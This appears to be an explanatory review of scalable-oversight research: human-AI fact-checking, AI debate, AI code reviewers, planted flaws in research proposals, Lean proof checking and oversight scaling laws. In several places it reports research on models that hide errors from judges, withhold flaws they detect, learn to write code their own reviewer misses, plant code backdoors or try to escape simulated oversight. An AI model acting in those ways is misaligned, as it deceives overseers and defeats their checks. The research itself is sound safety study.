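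The researchers used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

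People were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. They were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations from web pages improved from 71% to 79% when the AI was right, and did no worse when it was wrong.

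With this evidence-only help, the combined system reached 91.3%, better than people alone, the AI alone or the combination without help. Some of the last improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced raters gained nothing from the evidence, and those who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence did worse than those without help.

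*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with showing people answers. On questions where a model had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers didn't show this pattern.

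### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. The person has no single AI answer to defer to, and each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always agrees with this adviser is right 50% of the time, which is a much easier baseline to beat than always agreeing with a model that picks its own answers and is right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which a method like debate had helped human judges beat the harder baseline with a current model.

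Two recent studies found that debate can correct people's existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, with gains of about 7 points in both groups. A single adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56%.

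Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which was statistically significant. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

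The starting score was below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. More than half of the improvement therefore only brought people up to the level of guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in this experiment, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave confident votes more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

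AI models also judged these debates. Before reading them, five commercial models got 85–93% of the questions right when the researchers hadn't told them to hold a particular belief. A person who asked one of these models and accepted its answers would have scored far higher than the people who read the debates.

This comparison is a little unfair to debate, which researchers developed for situations where nobody can trust an AI to choose its own answer. But it also means that, although people became less wrong, the experiment doesn't show that they added anything to what the AI already knew. Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

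### When help works

The successes and failures differ most consistently in whether the person is better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams usually beat both when people were better than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI when it was better. They also did worse at making decisions, which is what raters do, than at creating content. The average loss didn't appear when only the experiments from 2022 and 2023 were counted.

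Jain and colleagues succeeded by finding the cases where people were still better than the AI. Their method depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Their figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors. About 125 of these, more than half, were in sentences that no person checked because the AI's confidence was above the cut-off. A better AI fact-checker would probably also leave fewer sentences where people could improve on its answers.

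The type of help matters too. People did well with quotations they could read and judge for themselves, and badly with verdicts and explanations. Debate experiments fit this pattern. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges when the debaters could draw on a text that the judges couldn't see. The judges then learned something from the debate besides the debaters' opinions. Without such a text, the results were inconsistent.

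However, evidence helps only people who understand it. Recchia's participants could use the whole web, but they were researching surgery and the law of evidence, where a beginner can find the right page and still misread it. Jain's raters mostly had to decide whether a quotation supported a sentence, which takes ordinary reading skill. Recchia's participants had also read the AI's verdict before they began, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies came from the subject and how much from the verdict.

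A programmer can check some critiques of the kind OpenAI studied. For example, they can confirm the bug in the list of n lists by running the code. But if a critique reports a subtle flaw that the programmer can't test for, accepting it means trusting the critic, much like someone reading GPT-4's opinion on surgery.

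## AI checkers on whole codebases, research proposals and new proofs

A programmer can often test a critique of a short function by running the function, but comments about a large codebase can take much longer to check. Trębacz, lead author of OpenAI's account of its newer code reviewer, said in a talk that several times a comment on her own code had looked wrong, and she saw that it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. OpenAI had also hired very experienced engineers to grade the reviewer's comments, and even they struggled to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

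### Comments that are worth checking

The new reviewer reads pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT unsuitable for this job. Most earlier review tools received only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, but the new reviewer can search all of a project's files and run the code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the team gave it both abilities.

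Developers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong, so the team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug would add five hours of work, and a false alarm wastes one hour on top of the time spent checking it. A comment that takes half an hour to check is then worth showing if it has more than a 25% chance of being right, and one that takes two hours needs more than a 50% chance. A comment that takes five hours to check isn't worth showing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes as much time as catching the bug would save.

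By this rule, a reviewer should report a problem that is hard to confirm only if the possible damage is very large. That makes sense for a product, but people most need a critic for problems that are hard to confirm. A developer who sees no comment also can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or found something too uncertain to report.

Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for automatic checks during training. No person has to read each complaint there, so they would rather catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms. McAleese and colleagues had left open which balance is best for training. With either balance, a model trained to pass such checks may start to write overcautious or stylised code.

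### What edits and thumbs-up measure

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company. The team followed how developers responded:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, that received comments | 36% |
| Comments on those pull requests that led to an edit | 46% |
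| Comments on human-written pull requests that led to an edit | 53% |
| Share of reactions to comments that were positive | Over 80% |

None of these numbers is based on known correct answers. A developer may act on a mistaken comment because making a harmless edit is quicker than working out whether the comment is right. Developers often made the edits with Codex's help, so the model that wrote the comment may also have written the fix. A correct comment may also lead to no edit if the developer gives up before the hour is over.

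Reactions come only from developers who choose to react. Both measures cover only what the reviewer wrote, not the bugs it missed. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be wrong more often about AI-written code, or people may take less care with code they didn't write themselves.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers about a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI-26. Of those who responded, 53.9% found the AI reviews of submitted papers useful, but only 13.8% said that one had changed their view of a paper. Nearly half (49.4%) thought the AI reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

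Tracking the code after it is merged would give a better measure. Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, as one would expect if the reviewer prevents errors. But they give no figures, and other improvements at OpenAI could have had the same effect.

### A model that reviews its own code

The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, which matters because a review helps only if it catches mistakes that the writer missed. Suppose the writer and the reviewer each miss 30% of the writer's mistakes. Then 9% of the mistakes get past both if their misses are independent, but 30% do if they miss the same ones.

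Training could make this worse, because a model rewarded for passing review might learn to write code with faults that its own reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues know of no clean way to measure this. They compare how often the reviewer raises useful points about Codex's code and about people's code, and say that the reviewer has remained similarly effective so far. But that comparison depends on developers' responses, which have the weaknesses already described.

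One of the team's experiments is less reassuring. They took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much the current reviewer could think before answering. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. This supports the assumption that checking work takes less effort than producing it.

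But the reviewer found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as its thinking budget shrank. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and Codex would produce this pattern, though the two sets of code may also differ in other ways. The test included only problems that a model had already reported and a person had already understood, so it can't measure how well the reviewer finds problems that people fail to recognise.

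### More code than people can review

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT had plenty of time to weigh each of its comments. That kind of attention became scarce at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests until April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written. The monthly number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

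| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people reviewed more changes than before, but that the number no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approving about twice as many changes without comment.

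Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and later bug fixes didn't noticeably increase. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, as well as code that has become harder to maintain. AI review may have been good enough for this company, but the company absorbed the extra work mainly by replacing human judgment with automation. An organisation that hires raters for RLHF could do the same if it had too many outputs to rate. Trębacz saw a milder form of this at OpenAI, where some developers had begun to treat the AI reviewer's approval as verification.

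### One flaw in a thousand words

A developer who doubts a comment about code can usually check it by running code, but people have to judge a research proposal before there are any results. OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research depended on people and AI being able to judge proposals well at that stage.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested models by planting flaws in research proposals, much as the CriticGPT team had planted bugs. They started with papers that three leading machine learning conferences had selected for special presentation. A language model rewrote an experiment from each paper as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long, and changed about 2% of the text to introduce a flaw. In about a fifth of the proposals, the altered experiment varies a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which one caused the result.

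The model reads both versions and picks the one it judges sounder. It sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it picked the original about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately.

The researchers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores. People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, and the researchers estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so even a perfect judge would probably score below 100%. There is no human score for comparison, because the people who checked the pairs saw the differences highlighted and knew that one version had a planted flaw.

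When the models made mistakes, they had often noticed the flaw but misjudged it. One altered experiment left certain failures out of its win rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original first, but praised it when it read the altered version first. In other cases, models excused a flaw because the proposal disclosed it or it was common practice in the field.

When the more capable models chose correctly in only one order, their explanation of that choice named the planted flaw more than 86% of the time. Saunders and colleagues worried about flaws that a model detects but doesn't state. These models could state the flaw but still fail to give it enough weight. A person relying on such a critic might read a persuasive case for the worse experiment.

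Models did much better when the researchers told them that one proposal was flawed and what kind of flaw to look for, but nobody has that information about a new proposal. There is also usually no sound version to compare it with. Every model did worse when it scored each proposal separately than when it compared the two directly. With separate scoring, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

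### Proposals on which experts disagree

Unlike tests with planted flaws, many arguments about research have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

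The researchers' first opinions agreed barely more often than chance. When one preferred a proposal, another shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion. The team then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

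The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Almost all the others, including Opus 5, had scores that guessing could have produced. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Part of the problem was that the models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions Baig and colleagues gave to both the researchers and the models said not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

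The researchers also had little time for careful judgment, with an average of six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The low agreement between researchers is a more basic problem for testing AI assistance. The 77% figure comes from pairs that the team selected because a researcher felt sure about them. Experts may not agree on ordinary proposals, and then an experimenter can't tell whether a critic has improved a rater's judgment or only changed it.

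Critics do better when they point out specific problems in finished work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. Experts could thus recognise problems that other experts had not reported, which is roughly how the 2022 and 2024 critics were supposed to help, though this material was much harder.

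The experts could still be wrong, and they rejected almost a fifth of these points. A second AI reviewer also adds less than a second person would. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people.

Models are also far better at research when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed one experiment after another, a separate coding agent ran them, and the final result received a score. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. It reached the same score with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost.

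Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the other two tests, so progress in AI may explain some of the contrast. But a model that can improve an experiment by trial and error may not be able to identify which untested proposal is sound. AI might therefore produce good research on measurable problems well before it can reliably help people judge research whose value nobody can measure.

### What Lean certifies

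Mathematicians can now check some AI work without relying on a critic's or reader's opinion, by using Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and axioms by fixed rules.

Kirchner and colleagues could only make their trained verifier harder to fool. Lean's kernel isn't trained, and a confident tone or clear layout doesn't affect its result. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and independent programs can repeat its checks.

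This kind of checking is valuable because AI now produces proofs that very few people could verify by reading. One of the most important is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the announcement of a Lean proof made with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. The function takes a complex number and returns another complex number. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

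Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, has a version that amounts to this:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib gives zeta a value there. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the theorem. A careful reader would also look up Mathlib's definition of ζ.

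Suppose an AI system produces a theorem titled "Riemann hypothesis" but adds the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. The theorem is true only because the zeta function has no zeros in that region. Lean would correctly accept the proof. Someone who read only the title would think the system had solved the famous problem, but a mathematician who read the statement would immediately see that it hadn't. Lean still leaves people with much less to check, because they only have to read a one-line statement instead of a proof that can run to many thousands of lines.

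People also need to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors put a placeholder where a step is missing and add their own axioms. With a false axiom, they could prove anything. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and reveals any placeholder, so a person can check for both without following the argument.

The same approach works for a program only if someone has stated exactly what the program should do. That is manageable for a function that sorts a list, but few requests to a coding assistant include such a statement. The approach seems unworkable for research proposals, because nobody has formally defined what makes one experiment sounder than another.

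Even in mathematics, a certificate from Lean doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Mathematicians want to know which idea makes a proof work and whether it would help with other problems, and a proof that Lean accepts may be as unreadable as the solutions from Kirchner's accuracy-only prover. AI could help by writing an explanation for people, much as Kim and Lee's translator does. Once Lean has accepted the proof and people have checked the statement, there is little danger of the explanation justifying a wrong answer. It could still misdescribe the argument, and a reader would have to compare it with the Lean proof to find out.

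## From checked exercises to outputs beyond human ability

Most requests to an AI system come with no formal statement for a program like Lean to check. People would have to evaluate superhuman answers to them with the kind of help that OpenAI tested, and OpenAI tested it mostly on work that a careful person could judge. The gains would carry over only if several things were true:

- A flaw comes down to something specific that a person can understand, and the critic states it.
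- People can tell a correct critique from a false alarm.
- The critic doesn't share the author's blind spots and has no incentive to hide its flaws.
- Developers can train authors and critics without known answers.
- Reliability survives when one assistant helps people judge the next.

Saunders and colleagues found signs that AI critics leave out some flaws they can detect, even when critiquing short summaries. This omission may therefore start well before the work being evaluated is superhuman.

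### When flaws become rare

Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. It reviews 1,000 outputs from a weak model, of which 40% are flawed, and 1,000 from a strong model, of which 2% are flawed.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs that the critic flags | 320 of 400 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound outputs that the critic flags | 120 of 600 | 196 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 7.5% |

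The critic is equally good at judging the weak model and the strong one. It is four times as likely to flag a flawed output as a sound one, so a flag quadruples the odds that an output is flawed. Those odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3 for the weak model, but only from 1:49 to 4:49 for the strong model, where more than nine in ten flags are false alarms.

The results then depend heavily on the person who checks the flags. Suppose this person confirms 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly accepts 10% of the false alarms. For the weak model, 96% of the outputs they reject are flawed. For the strong model, they reject about 14 flawed outputs and 20 sound ones. To make 90% of those rejections correct, they would have to dismiss more than 99% of the false alarms. Only 16 of the 212 flags point to real flaws. At an hour per flag, which Trębacz sometimes needed for a comment on her own code, that is about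 13 hours of checking for each real flaw.

OpenAI's experiments didn't put people in this position, because half of the maths solutions that Kirchner's contractors judged were wrong, and every program in the comparison between CriticGPT and people contained a known bug. A critic's flags could stay as reliable on a stronger model if it raised far fewer false alarms. For 73% of its flags on the strong model to be right, the critic in the example would have to flag about 0.6% of sound outputs instead of 20%.

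People may also fail to notice when their own checks are too weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A critic might help by supplying the missing test, but these results give little reason to think people would know when to doubt a critic that supplied only an argument.

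### How a weak judge could check a strong model

The best reason for optimism comes from complexity theory, where a weak verifier can sometimes check a much stronger prover. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verifier may need to read very little.

Suppose an answer is the output of a computation with a million steps, each combining two earlier results. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Identifying one step among a million takes 20 bits, and reading its result and two inputs takes three more. For a computation with s steps, the total is log₂(s) + 3 bits, so a billion steps would take only 33. The same method lets a judge settle any problem in PSPACE after reading a tiny part of the debate.

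Bob helps the judge in the same way that a critic helps a rater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large code change. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing model challenges one step, a call to a library, and the coding model quotes the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one documented. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

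The proof about the million steps assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and will find any mistake. Real critics have limits, but in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues they improved along with the models they checked. Critics wouldn't need unlimited power if they always stayed good enough to find the mistakes of the models they review. Whether they can stay that good depends on how well a model can hide a mistake, including from itself.

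### Mistakes that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a serious problem in debates where people argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody had a practical way to locate.

One example of the problem uses RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. The honest debater says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

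Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing. The physics arguments worried them more. In those, the dishonest debater keeps adding sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. After enough of these, some are false and together they support the wrong answer, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know which ones are false. A long honest argument looks much the same to the judge, because in both cases one side says every step is very probably right and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere.

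Checking a random sample of the steps could easily miss one fatal error. A critic in Bob's position could truthfully report that the conclusion looks wrong, but it couldn't point to a specific flaw for a rater to confirm. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only the conclusions those debaters have the resources to verify.

### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

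Prover-estimator debate responds to this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she correctly identifies.

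Suppose Alice hides one false sub-claim among ten and neither debater can find it. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides another flaw the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains very little from this strategy.

But Bob could use the same pessimism against a correct argument. An honest Alice can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ.

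Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Her claim fails only if about a quarter of those studies are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use Lean for mathematical sub-claims and keep debate for less precise ones. For code, they would have Alice supply enough tests that her claim doesn't depend on any single one.

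The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so it gives up some usefulness for safety. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Alice must be able to answer all her own sub-claims. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per level. The proof that a good enough Bob exists uses the correct answers to construct him. Developers wouldn't have those answers, so ordinary training would have to produce him some other way. The researchers had to repair the main theorem because the first version defined stability incorrectly.

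*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of these weaknesses. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her sub-claims at random for further debate. The structure of the argument determines how likely he is to pick each one.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers support a claim, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random exposes an error at least a quarter of the time. With three levels of similar arguments, one debate catches her at least one time in 64, and about 300 debates catch her 99% of the time. Judging every claim at the bottom level would take nearly a million human judgments. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim,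 a single mistake would overturn the majority, and her opponent, Bob, can win by pointing this out.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only people's judgments, without information about how they reach them. The result strengthens the case for AI assistance when many independent pieces of evidence support an answer, but weakens it when every known argument for the answer depends on a long chain of human judgments that must all be right.

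Both papers are theoretical and define the correct answer to the smallest questions as whatever people judge it to be, but real people make mistakes even on small questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges spotted some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

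### Questions with nothing small to check

Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Much of that confidence comes from having seen many similar cases rather than from a chain of steps, and a model may learn the same way.

Long-range forecasts are an example. Suppose one model puts the chance of a major war in the next thirty years at 20% and another at 60%. A critic can point out a wrong figure or an overlooked precedent in either forecast. Even after both models correct such mistakes, their forecasts may still differ because they weight the precedents differently, and a person may find those weights as hard to judge as the original question. We will learn the outcome too late to use it to train either model, and it won't show which probability was reasonable, because an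 event with a 20% chance sometimes happens.

A record of good short-range forecasts would help, and people can collect one. But forecasting next year's events may require different skills from forecasting events decades away. For this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano think people would need some reason to trust what the model has learned in general, since they couldn't verify each answer through debate.

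### Critics that make the author's mistakes

A critic built on the same model as the author may share its blind spots, but so may a different model. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A simple measure of similarity compares this with how often they actually agree:

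similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate and agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is 0.5. The second model then makes 55% of the first model's mistakes, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to questions with more than two options and compared 130 models. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. The researchers also had nine models judge answers from 39 others, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.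 The preference for similar models weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and their results don't show what causes the trend. Later studies found shared errors on other tasks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.65. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest, so choosing a critic from another family may not make its errors much more independent.

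*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. All the models share the same outcomes, so their errors can be correlated even if their forecasts aren't. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

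Using a different model as the second critic can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts recorded in the run logs as written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

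### Training when nobody has the answers

For superhuman work, developers would often lack the answer keys and known bugs that OpenAI used for training in 2024, so they would have to rely more on AI judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that public leaderboards rarely test whether such a judge agrees with an independent evaluator. A model's reward can therefore rise without any new evidence that the model has become more capable. The survey recommends occasional checks by experts, which help only as long as experts can evaluate the work.

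Prover-estimator debate might also let developers check, without an answer key, whether training had worked. In theory, if Alice's average reward is high, she must usually be answering correctly. But this holds only if Bob is close to the best opponent that his computing power allows. Alice would also earn high rewards against a weak Bob, and developers would find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

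### Layers of oversight

Leike and colleagues proposed using each assistant to help train the next, and critics of critics would be one way to do this. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging that judgment is easier still. It reports supporting evidence from experiments with people and AI systems. These easier judgments are useful only if they still depend on whether the original work is sound. A person three layers removed from the work might reward a tidy argument about a critique that had missed the real flaw.

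Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how reliability changes as the gap between overseer and AI grows. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. From the results, they gave every model one Elo score as an overseer (G) and another as an opponent (H). The overseer's chance of winning is:

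P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then measured how both scores rise with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, as the measure of general ability. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

A large capability gap can be split into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the calculation multiplies their probabilities. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. If the overseer's and opponent's skills both rise point for point with general ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200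 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33%. Five equal steps give a slightly lower overall success rate than four. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

For their own games, Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps and estimated the chance of success against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

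| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, which helps explain why debate looks much better than the rest. The trends are more informative than these totals. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no more persuasive, which fits the hope that oversight improves along with AI. In Backdoor Code, the attackers' scores rose faster than the overseers' because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than weaker models' were, so the attackers'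 advantage might stop growing once nearly all of their backdoors work.

The estimates extend straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 and before, and assume that skill never levels off. They also assume that opposing debaters compete, although advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently.

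Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, so the result could be too low or too high. If the same few weaknesses decided every step in the four-step example, the chain could succeed up to 76% of the time. If each overseer passed on small faults that made the next step harder, the chain would succeed less than 33% of the time. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth.
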